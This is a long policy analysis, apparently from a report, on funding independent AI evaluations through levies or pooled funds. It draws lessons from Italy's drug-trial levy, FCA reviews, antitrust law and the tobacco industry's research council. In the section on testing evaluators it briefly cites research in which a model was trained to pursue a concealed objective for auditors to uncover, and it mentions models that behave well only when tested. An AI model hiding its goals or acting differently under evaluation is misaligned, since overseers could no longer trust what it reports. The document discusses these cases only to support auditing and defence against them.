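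Under the *Deed of Amendment* (2023), Meta appoints the trustees of the Oversight Board's trust and names their chair, whose vote decides a tie. Meta can also tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, after the first two years and again around the end of each three-year term. The trustees need Meta's consent to amend the trust's rules, move its money to another trust or invest it in anything but one money market fund.

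In May 2026 Meta promised enough new money to keep its Oversight Board operating through 2028, which board co-chair Carozza welcomed in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The board's trust protects individual decisions fairly well, since Meta cannot cut off a member's pay over one ruling. It offers less protection against gradual pressure, because trustees depend on Meta for another term and the board depends on it for more money. An AI fund would need someone other than the developers to appoint its governors.

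When Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a financial firm, it can order an independent review by a "skilled person", usually a consulting or accounting firm. The FCA always sets the scope, and the firm under review pays. Reviews completed in 2025–26 cost an average of £2.5 million, more than the $2 million assumed here for an AI evaluation.

The FCA decides case by case whether to hire the reviewer itself or let the firm propose one for its approval, according to its *Skilled person reviews*. In 2025–26 it ordered 31 reviews and chose the reviewer for five of them. In the following three months it ordered eight and chose none. Eleven reviewers did all the work in 2025–26, so this is a small market too.

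The FCA may have good reasons, since it avoids running a tender when the firm signs the contract. The FCA also controls the scope of the review, a power that OpenAI kept in the Hugging Face investigation. But a reviewer who hopes for more work still has reason to please the firms that nominate it. If an AI law merely allowed a regulator to choose evaluators, developers might still choose most of them, so the law should make selection by the neutral body the default.

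### A regulator, a nonprofit or the industry

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Frontier AI has all of these features. The comparison did not measure which regimes worked best, so it is evidence of common practice but not of what governments should do.

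Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, which require access to a model's inner workings, and that private auditors do most checks of management and security. They think a public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. If a regulator does much of the testing itself, it is the natural host for a fund. A regulator can order a developer to open its records, but pay limits make specialists hard to recruit, and a new government can quickly change the regulator's priorities.

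An independent nonprofit can pay more than a government agency and is somewhat less affected by elections. It usually lacks the power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it would have to rely on a regulator for both. The best division of work seems to be for the nonprofit to choose and pay evaluators, and for the regulator to enforce access and decide how the findings affect a release.

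An industry-led body could start soonest, and there is precedent for one. Koivula and Tlaie note that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers, the beginning of Germany's TÜV testing organisations. But they want an independent nonprofit to run their proposed AI fund, partly because competitors that pool money may run into antitrust law. The AI Safety Fund's first manager was such a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute.

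### When competitors share a fund

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including one in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver.

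By then, OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). A general antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* gives the administration's view in its title, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection.

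A pool that only pays for tests should not need an antitrust exemption, because paying for a test does not reduce what anyone sells. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The legal risk rises if members also promise one another not to release a model until the fund has finished testing it, because that is an agreement to hold back products. A voluntary pool should therefore leave each developer free to decide on its own releases, although this makes the pool weaker. Only a government can make release depend on the test result without that antitrust risk.

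The administrator would also hold secrets that competitors must not share with each other, such as the planned release date and abilities of each unreleased model. It should not disclose one developer's notices to the others. Members should not jointly fix evaluators' pay or agree to stop hiring an evaluator that has embarrassed them.

The boiler industry also shows the risk of letting companies judge their rivals' safety. In the 1970s an executive of the leading American maker of a boiler safety device used his position on an engineering society's committee to obtain a letter that cast doubt on a competitor's product. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. An AI pool that let Alphabet's staff help choose who tested Developer C's model would invite the same accusation, even if the staff acted honestly.

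Developers that want to start a pool can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object. They could also register the pool under a 1993 law on joint research and production, if the testing qualifies. Registration would normally limit a successful antitrust plaintiff to its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

A compulsory levy largely avoids the antitrust problem, because developers pay it under a statute rather than by agreement with one another. A state could still lose this advantage by putting developers in charge of the fund. North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, drove cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it.

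## Funding independent drug trials from levies on pharmaceutical companies

Drug companies, like frontier AI developers, mostly choose and pay the people who test their products. Since 2005, Italy has used a levy on drug companies to fund trials they don't control, though companies still run the trials that get their own drugs approved. The levy-funded trials have answered questions that companies had little reason to study, but the programme has been slow and has stopped for years at a time.

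### How sponsorship relates to results

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug gives the regulator, the FDA, results from trials that the company designed and controlled. It often hires university researchers or a contract research organisation, a firm that runs trials for a fee. Rodwin points out in *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy* that these researchers depend on the company for income and report to it rather than to the FDA.

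The best-known measurement of how company sponsorship affects study results is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Finding, in sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
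|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common in sponsored studies than in independent ones. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as moderate and that of the evidence on conclusions as low. The range for harms is so wide that it shows almost nothing.

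Sponsored studies' methods for assigning patients to treatments and following them up were about as good as those of other studies, and their blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment) was better, so careless methods do not explain the difference. According to TranspariMED (2017), the reviewers suggested that sponsors influence results by framing the questions and selectively reporting favourable results. For example, a company can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival. Rodwin cites trials in which doctors gave the competing drug incorrectly, which made the sponsor's drug look better.

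Companies' trials might also succeed more often even if nobody influenced them, because companies tend to pay for large trials only when earlier results look promising. Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, unlike the plants that researchers in Gujarat assigned to the new audit system, so the figures may overstate the bias.

Comparing studies of the same kind of drug reduces this problem. *Remove the For-Profit Variable from Clinical Drug Trials*, an opinion piece, describes research on a group of anaemia drugs that increased patients' risk of death. None of the company-sponsored studies reported the danger, while 90% of the others did. But the independent studies came later, so their researchers may have known better what to look for.

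Partial independence from company funding may help a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those that also had other funders. Even 80% is high, though prominent trials are not typical.

The Cochrane findings suggest that the administrator of an AI evaluation fund needs to check who chose the question and what the evaluator compared the model with, as well as whether the evaluator followed its method.

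### A charge on drug promotion

Italy's levy comes from article 48 of a 2003 decree, quoted in a decision by the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA, 2026). By 30 April each year, every drug company must certify what it spent the year before on promoting its products to doctors, pharmacists and other health workers, and pay 5% of that amount, excluding staff costs, into a fund at AIFA. The law reserves half of the fund for research.

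A company that spent €100 million on promotion, including €60 million on staff such as sales representatives, would owe 5% of the remaining €40 million. Half of that €2 million charge would go to research. The base is weak because companies certify their own spending and can lower the charge by relying more on sales staff. It is also unrelated to what trials cost.

The law directs the research money mainly towards trials that compare drugs with one another, drugs for rare diseases, and unapproved uses of drugs. Companies have little reason to pay for such work. If doctors already prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, a good result will add few sales and a bad one will reduce them. If the patent has expired, rival manufacturers will share any benefit.

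Between 2005 and 2018 AIFA held nine calls for proposals and funded 282 studies, according to De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*. Of these, 111 concerned rare diseases or rare cancers and received €43.5 million. Companies now pay a further 2% of promotional spending.

### Choosing the studies

In 2025, AIFA offered €20 million for trials on antibiotic resistance or on fitting treatment to individual patients, under rules that limited companies' involvement (AIFA, 2025). Only public or nonprofit institutions could apply, and neither the institution nor the lead researcher could have a financial interest in the company that made the drug. AIFA would pay up to €1 million per study, and private money could cover only the cost of the drugs being tested.

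A panel scores each proposal from 1 to 9 on five criteria: originality, scientific quality, feasibility, value to the health service, and the researchers' experience. A proposal needs at least 25 of the 45 points to qualify. AIFA's board approves the final ranking, and any unspent money goes to later calls.

The panel is not very independent of AIFA, which employs 12 of its 19 unpaid members. Two of them, De Paola and Galliccia, were the lead authors on the 2026 paper on rare-disease trials, so it gives an insider's view. An agency that approved a drug may be reluctant to fund a trial that could show the approval was a mistake. But AIFA can also act on trial results. After one levy-funded study of low-dose rituximab, an antibody drug, in patients with a rare complication of hepatitis C, AIFA let the national health service provide that dose to everyone with that complication.

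### What the trials found

The Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) approved 64 rare-disease projects from 2005 to 2007 and set aside €13.7 million for them. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016) followed up these projects in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*. Of the 62 that went ahead, 39 (63%) had published results by November 2015. After adjusting for the shorter time later projects had to publish, Traversa and colleagues estimated a 77% chance of publication within about nine years.

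The publication rate for AIFA-funded studies compares well with that of other research. In a study of 894 patient trials approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 59% had led to a full publication after a median of almost 12 years. AIFA's contracts required researchers to publish, which probably helped. Under the contracts, AIFA also released money only as a study reached agreed milestones, and institutions had to return unspent money if a study stopped early.

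Traversa and colleagues classed four of the published studies as potential breakthroughs. Three of them compared existing treatments:

- **Polycythaemia vera**, a disease in which the body makes too many red blood cells. Doctors can thin the blood to different degrees, and a trial with 365 patients compared two targets. The rate of major blood clots and deaths from heart and circulatory disease was almost four times as high under the looser target.
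- **Acute myeloid leukaemia**. In a trial of 252 patients preparing for a transplant, 7.9% of those on a newer drug combination died within a year from causes other than a relapse, compared with 17.2% on the standard one.
- **Haemophilia A**, in which blood lacks a clotting protein. A trial with 251 patients compared protein taken from donated plasma with a more expensive version made by genetic engineering. Patients on the engineered version were almost twice as likely to develop antibodies that stop the treatment working.

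The savings from acting on the haemophilia result could have paid for the whole group of studies. Italy spent about €200 million on the protein in 2015, and the engineered version made up 80% of use. If it also made up 80% of spending, or €160 million, and the plasma version cost 30% less, a complete switch would have saved €48 million a year.

The fourth study, co-funded by a charity, extended a gene therapy for a rare immune disorder to more patients and led to an agreement with a drug company to develop the treatment. Independent funding can therefore also pay for early work that a company later takes over.

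The follow-up has weaknesses as a test of the programme. Traversa and colleagues judged each study's importance from its authors' own conclusions, and researchers have reasons to present their work as important. The follow-up also left out the proposals that AIFA rejected, some of which may have found other funding and done just as well.

### Interruptions and delays

AIFA dropped the rare-disease area after 2007. It held further calls in 2008, 2010 and 2012, but did not finalise the 2012 call until March 2016, by which time the whole programme was on hold. Traversa and colleagues mention scepticism about the role and quality of independent research, and suspect that a lack of quick results led to a short-sighted decision. Half of the published studies appeared more than 74 months after their contracts were signed, so officials looking for results after three years would have found very few.

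The programme resumed with calls in 2016, 2017 and 2018, then stopped again until 2023. The law kept requiring companies to pay, so funding was secure, but calls were still irregular. When the €20 million call opened in September 2025, AIFA's president spoke of having restarted the programme, and AIFA (2025) describes independent research as one of his priorities.

The two calls from 2025 have moved slowly. The first, on rare diseases, received 100 proposals by its deadline of 23 July 2025 (AIFA, 2025). Almost 11 months later, on 15 June 2026, AIFA chose 19 projects and awarded them about €17.6 million (AIFA, 2026).

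AIFA (2025) counted 107 proposals for the second call after it closed on 18 November. The agency did not name a panel to judge them until 28 July 2026, more than eight months later, when it reused the panel it had appointed for the first call. The winners must still sign contracts and get permission for their trials, which may last up to three years. The longest trials are therefore unlikely to finish before 2030, although the board approved the money in March 2025.

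The levy has not made independent trials common either. Of the 669 trials that AIFA authorised in 2024, only 43 were academic trials run by Italian institutions, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Tumori. Troppo pochi i centri in grado di promuovere la ricerca indipendente* (2026). The article quotes a cancer specialist who calls this a serious crisis. De Paola and colleagues find that companies sponsor the great majority of rare-disease trials in Italy and that the noncommercial share has been shrinking since 2022. The decline might have been worse without the levy, but AIFA's money is too little to change who does most of the testing.

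### Proposals to replace company-run trials

American doctors and politicians have proposed much larger pools since around 1960. At Senate hearings on the drug industry, Maxwell Finland of Harvard Medical School suggested that the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, should organise drug tests. He warned that "some people cannot perhaps divorce their judgment from the sources of their support". He preferred a body outside the FDA, so that the FDA would not have to judge its own research.

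Rodwin describes a plan from the early 1960s in which drug companies would pay into a common fund instead of paying drug testers directly. A board of scientists and representatives of the public and industry would pay the testers from the fund. Another doctor, Harry Dowling, proposed giving the FDA money to commission an independent test whenever a company's evidence did not satisfy it. His plan resembles the back-checks in Gujarat and would have cost far less than testing every drug.

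In 2004 Marcia Angell, a doctor, made the most complete proposal for such a levy. Drug companies would pay a percentage of their revenue to fund an Institute for Prescription Drug Trials within the National Institutes of Health. University researchers would run the trials, and the FDA would use the results, which would be public, to decide whether to approve each drug. The economist Dean Baker instead proposed using public money to hire independent testing companies on long-term federal contracts.

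Congress adopted none of these plans. Rodwin mainly blames opposition from the drug industry. Some doctors also had doubts. In 1962, a New York Academy of Medicine report rejected a national testing office as too bureaucratic and as unacceptable to manufacturers and clinicians. Governments instead tightened the rules for company-run trials. In 1962, Congress required proof that new drugs work, in 1970 the FDA set standards for that proof, and in 2007 Congress required companies to register trials publicly. Drug companies also pay the FDA to review their evidence, but they still produce most of it themselves.

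These reforms made a pooled fund seem less urgent, and such a fund would have been very expensive. Hypothetically, if 100 drugs a year each needed a $50 million trial, the fund would cost $5 billion a year. An administrator with less money would have to decide which companies' drugs waited for trials while their patents got closer to expiring.

Cost is a weaker objection to independent testing for AI than for drugs. There are only a few frontier developers, and at the $2 million per evaluation assumed earlier, a pooled fund could test all their major models for less than many companies spend on a single drug. Developers would still object to waiting for the evaluations.

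### Grants for research, contracts for release tests

An AI fund could follow Italy's example by leaving developers' own tests in place and paying for studies they neglect. It might compare the safeguards of several developers' models, or test whether a cheap safety method works as well as an expensive one. A developer has little reason to publish either study if its own product might do badly. A few million dollars a year would pay for several such studies, and a legislature that could not agree on a full pool could start with them. But developers would still have a conflict of interest when testing their own new models.

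If the fund also commissions tests before release, it should keep evaluators on standing contracts instead of using grant calls, so that they can start within days of a developer's notice. Italy's rare-disease call took 11 months from the deadline to the awards. A developer that released a model every two months would have released five in that time.

Grant calls suit questions that will still matter in several years, such as how to detect a model that behaves well only when tested. The administrator should hold these calls on fixed dates and appoint the panel before proposals arrive. AIFA would have saved months by doing this. The administrator should also pay for tests that evaluators can reuse on later models, because a study that takes six years to publish may describe a model that nobody still uses.

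## Checking whether evaluators have become independent

A levy ends a developer's control over its evaluator's fee, but pooling the money may only shift bias. Evaluators would still need developers' cooperation, and they would also depend on the fund administrator for work. That shift may still help, because outsiders can watch one administrator more easily than a dozen private contracts. But if the administrator prefers mild reports, it could bias every evaluation the fund pays for.

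### Developers still hold the evidence

Auditors can be financially independent and still not get the evidence they need. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for that data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which delayed their audits, as Kalkar and colleagues recount.

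Frontier developers have more control than that agency did, because they decide what to show each evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. They also report that when a company's computers are overloaded, it sometimes switches to a weaker version of a model without telling the evaluator, who may then test something other than the product on sale.

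A levy law should also make access compulsory, because a levy alone would leave evaluators dependent on developers for access. The developer-pays model is still worse, since evaluators depend on developers for both access and fees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) proposes putting money and access into the same multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

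Financial auditing also has a remedy for refusals. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the evaluator to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the missing evidence against the company. Suppose a developer says its model refuses 99% of requests for help with hacking but won't share the test records. The evaluator would report the safeguard as unproven, and the regulator would decide on the model's release as if the safeguard did not exist.

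### Depending on one buyer

Financial auditors often have to limit how much they earn from a single client, typically to 10% or 15% of their total fees. An evaluator that worked only for the fund would get all its income from one source.

People tend to favour whoever hires them, even without being told to. In an experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists were paid to assess the same offenders' files. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the offenders higher risk scores.

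A fund administrator has no model to sell, so it has less reason than a developer to want a particular answer. But it may want to avoid lawsuits, protect its budget or stay on good terms with ministers, and evaluators would soon learn which reports cause it trouble. Multi-year contracts would help, as would requiring the administrator to publish its reasons for dropping an evaluator. Evaluators should also be free to take work from insurers, charities and foreign governments. Stein and colleagues recommend paying for outside auditors with both public money and industry fees, which would make the fund less dependent on developers.

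### Following the government's priorities

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government can lower the priority of such subjects without any developer influencing the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues note that governments often specialise in risks that match their national priorities.

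Elected governments are entitled to choose what public bodies examine. The danger is that political preferences will also affect what those bodies find, or that officials will drop a subject without saying so. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political conflicts of interest are harder to identify than financial ones and leave the remedy to further research.

Giving outsiders most of the seats on the fund's board is probably not enough. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC and is funded by them. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually comes to neglect public priorities.

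They would let a small group with security clearance use government intelligence to improve the tests, but not to write them. They also want protected funding for work on subjects such as privacy. A levy law could go further by listing the dangers the fund must cover and reserving perhaps a tenth of its budget for questions evaluators propose.

### Shares and job offers

Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it. If an evaluator owns $1 million of a developer's shares and a critical report cuts their value by 5%, the evaluator loses $50,000. Excluding all shareholders would leave too few experts, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the developer they assess, and let other team members own shares if they disclose them.

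Evaluators' hopes of a job at a company they evaluate are harder to disclose. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did.

The prospect of an industry job can also encourage good work. Kempf (2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate rating analysts, and that bias was concentrated among the few who rated securities underwritten by their future employers. A permanent ban on joining the industry would therefore be excessive, and would discourage people from becoming evaluators.

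A narrower rule would stop evaluators from joining a developer they had recently tested. American rating agencies must review an analyst's recent work when the analyst leaves for a company whose ratings they helped decide, and an AI fund could review departing evaluators' work in the same way. Better pay and career prospects would also help, since Nguyen and colleagues worry that evaluation will become a route to a job at a developer.

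### An interest in finding danger

Evaluators may also exaggerate risks, because an alarming finding attracts attention, donations and perhaps a larger levy, while a report that a model is safe may attract none of these.

Koppl and Sacks (2013) found that some American states partly funded crime laboratories through fees that defendants paid only if convicted. This gave the laboratories a financial reason to find evidence of guilt, though it does not prove that they acted on it. *Warning*, an essay about research on smoking, alleges that anti-tobacco funders all but dictate conclusions. Its author had received tobacco industry grants and so was an interested party, but developers would make similar accusations against an AI fund.

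Shared beliefs could have the same effect without any money. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026) that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same circles and think alike about AI risks. Such a group might overstate the dangers it already worries about and miss others.

Paying evaluators the same fee whatever the result removes the most direct incentive to skew their findings. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell repairs to the companies they assess, since they would then profit from finding faults. They also want reports to separate planned tests from later exploration, because an evaluator that tries 200 unplanned attacks and describes only the one that worked can make a fairly robust model look fragile.

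### The Council for Tobacco Research

The worst precedent for a pooled fund comes from the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to respond to research linking smoking to lung cancer. Their public relations adviser, John Hill, persuaded them that funding science and using it to sow doubt would be better than shunning it (*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*).

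On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies announced a joint research committee in 448 newspapers. They promised to pay for independent work by scientists of "unimpeachable integrity". The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

On paper the arrangement had some features of a good pool, since several rivals paid into it and it had a scientific advisory board. But according to a Department of Justice court filing, industry lawyers could also recommend "Special Projects", which the Council administered and which helped the companies prepare expert witnesses. The department's later brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, summarises the trial judge's findings that the companies used the Council and separate accounts run by lawyers to jointly finance research "calculated to yield favorable results". The judge also found that they then cited the scientists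 as disinterested without revealing who had paid them.

The companies argued in their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the government had not met specific requirements of the racketeering law it had sued under. Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled that they had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. On appeal, their lawyers made legal arguments but did not challenge her findings of fact. The appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009).

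The Council had already dissolved in 1998 as part of legal settlements between the industry and American states. Kessler's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* permanently bars the companies from helping to manage or control the Council or any successor.

No single cigarette company controlled the Council, but pooling did not help because none of them would gain from proof that cigarettes cause cancer. Pooling might work slightly better with AI developers, since each might be glad to see a rival's model fail. But they would all suffer from a finding that applied to every model, for example that a standard training method teaches models to hide their intentions. If developers controlled a pool, the evaluations it funded would probably be weakest on dangers that all their models share.

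A fund can protect its independence by keeping the companies that pay for it out of its management and its choice of questions. The Health Effects Institute has supported credible research with industry money under broadly similar rules. An AI fund should also publish the proposals it rejects, leaving out any dangerous details, so that outsiders can see which questions it has avoided.

### Five ways to test independence

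Evaluators may not follow even good rules, so someone needs to test the system. The fund administrator should not do this, because it would be assessing its own work. In the United States, Congress's audit agency could run the tests or hire others to do so.

In a back-check, a second team would rerun a random sample of the evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model. Back-checks exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. An honest evaluator will make some mistakes, but those mistakes should not nearly all favour the developer.

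**A blind second evaluation** gives another evaluator the same question and lets them choose the method. They must not know what the first evaluator concluded, who paid for the work or whether the developer complained. This can reveal that the first evaluator chose a convenient method, which a back-check would miss because it reuses that method. It will not reveal a bias that both evaluators share, so the second should come from a different professional circle.

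**Planted flaws** let us test evaluators against a known right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely, but the result suggests that even an independent evaluator may miss a serious fault if it has poor access.

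The teams in that experiment knew they were looking for something. A test of everyday honesty should resemble an ordinary assignment, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among evaluators' routine work where feasible. The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed mock cases into its laboratories' normal work since 2015. Disguising a test would be harder in AI, because evaluators would expect to hear from a developer about a new model. The tester would need either a developer's help or a modified open-weight model to present as a new release.

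Some of the test models should have no planted flaws. An alarmist evaluator that finds every planted flaw but also reports dangers in harmless models would get a perfect score if every test model were flawed.

**Comparing fund-paid with developer-paid evaluations** addresses the purpose of the levy most directly. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors will soon produce developer-paid reports, which could serve as a baseline if the companies agree to release enough of them. But harsher reports under a fund would not necessarily be more accurate, as the disagreement over Italy's municipal auditors showed. A better test would randomly assign evaluators to the two arrangements and give both groups the same planted flaws to find.

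A public record would list each assignment, the evaluator, any objection or refusal of access by the developer, and the overall verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. Adding evaluators' later assignments and job moves would let outsiders check whether criticism had harmed anyone's career. The record should name the evaluators, since anonymous totals could hide the fact that one strict evaluator was being punished.

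The tester should decide what counts as failure before seeing any results. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Test | Result that should count as failure | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Back-checks | At least 13 of 16 disagreements favour the developer | The second team is stricter with everyone |
| Blind second evaluation | The first evaluator is milder mainly towards the fund's largest payers | Those payers' models are harder to judge |
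| Planted flaws | An evaluator misses three of five flaws that a good one would find 90% of the time | Poor skills or restricted access |
| Fund-paid against developer-paid | Fund-paid evaluators miss just as large a share of the flaws, in a test big enough to detect a difference | Developer-paid evaluators were already honest |
| Public record | Evaluators regularly get less work after adverse reports | Those reports were badly done |

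If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, 13 or more of 16 would favour the developer only about 1% of the time.

An evaluator that fails to report a planted flaw may be biased or incompetent, and its working notes can often show which. If the notes never mention the flaw, the evaluator probably did not find it. If the notes clearly describe the flaw but the report omits it, a single case is enough to justify an investigation.

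### Why a convincing comparison needs 62 cases in each group

Suppose developer-paid evaluators miss 30% of real dangers and fund-paid evaluators miss 10%. A small study could easily fail to detect this large improvement, because each group might miss two dangers in ten by chance.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level). They often also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (the power). The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is then:

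**n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62**

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The 0.2 is the average of the two rates at which evaluators miss dangers, and the 0.8 is one minus that average. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so smaller differences take many more cases to detect. Detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20% would take about 290 cases in each group.

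Each case must contain a real danger, because evaluators can only miss a danger that exists. If a quarter of ordinary evaluations involved such a danger, 62 cases would require 248 evaluations. The earlier $50 million budget pays for 16 scheduled evaluations a year, so the fund-paid group alone would take more than 15 years to assemble. By then, the models and tests would be very different from those at the start.

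The number of cases needed may be even higher. The formula assumes that cases are statistically independent, but an evaluator that is lenient once will probably be lenient again. Sixty-two cases from three organisations therefore contain less information than 62 cases from 62 organisations. Frontier AI has only a handful of qualified evaluators, so its cases would come from few organisations.

### What fewer cases can reveal

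Planted flaws shorten the wait considerably, because every one counts as a case and the tester can make as many as the budget allows. Having a fund-paid and a developer-paid evaluator examine the same flawed model also helps, because differences in difficulty between models then matter less. In the best case, where the fund-paid evaluators miss only flaws that the developer-paid ones also miss, about 37 flaws would be enough, requiring 74 examinations instead of 124.

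A government deciding whether to keep a fund could also accept weaker evidence than scientific journals usually require. If it tolerated a 20% risk of a false alarm instead of 5%, it would need about 36 cases in each group.

Very small tests can catch very bad evaluators. An evaluator that normally misses 10% of flaws has less than a 1% chance of missing three or more out of five, so that result would be a strong warning. Passing is much less informative, because an evaluator that misses 30% of flaws would still miss fewer than three of the five about 84% of the time. Even an evaluator that caught all ten flaws in a test could have a true miss rate of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

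A single evaluation can also contain hundreds of saved conversations or scored tasks. Rereading a random sample could show whether the evaluator recorded them accurately, and would provide far more data than counting final verdicts. But it would give little evidence about whether the evaluator asked the right questions, and the results for one model might not hold for another.

Direct evidence can reveal interference even in a single case. The case against the tobacco companies relied heavily on their own internal documents. The law should therefore require developers, evaluators and the administrator to keep draft reports, requests for changes and correspondence about assignments. After a serious incident, an investigator could compare what the evaluator knew with what it reported, and find out who asked for any changes to the drafts.
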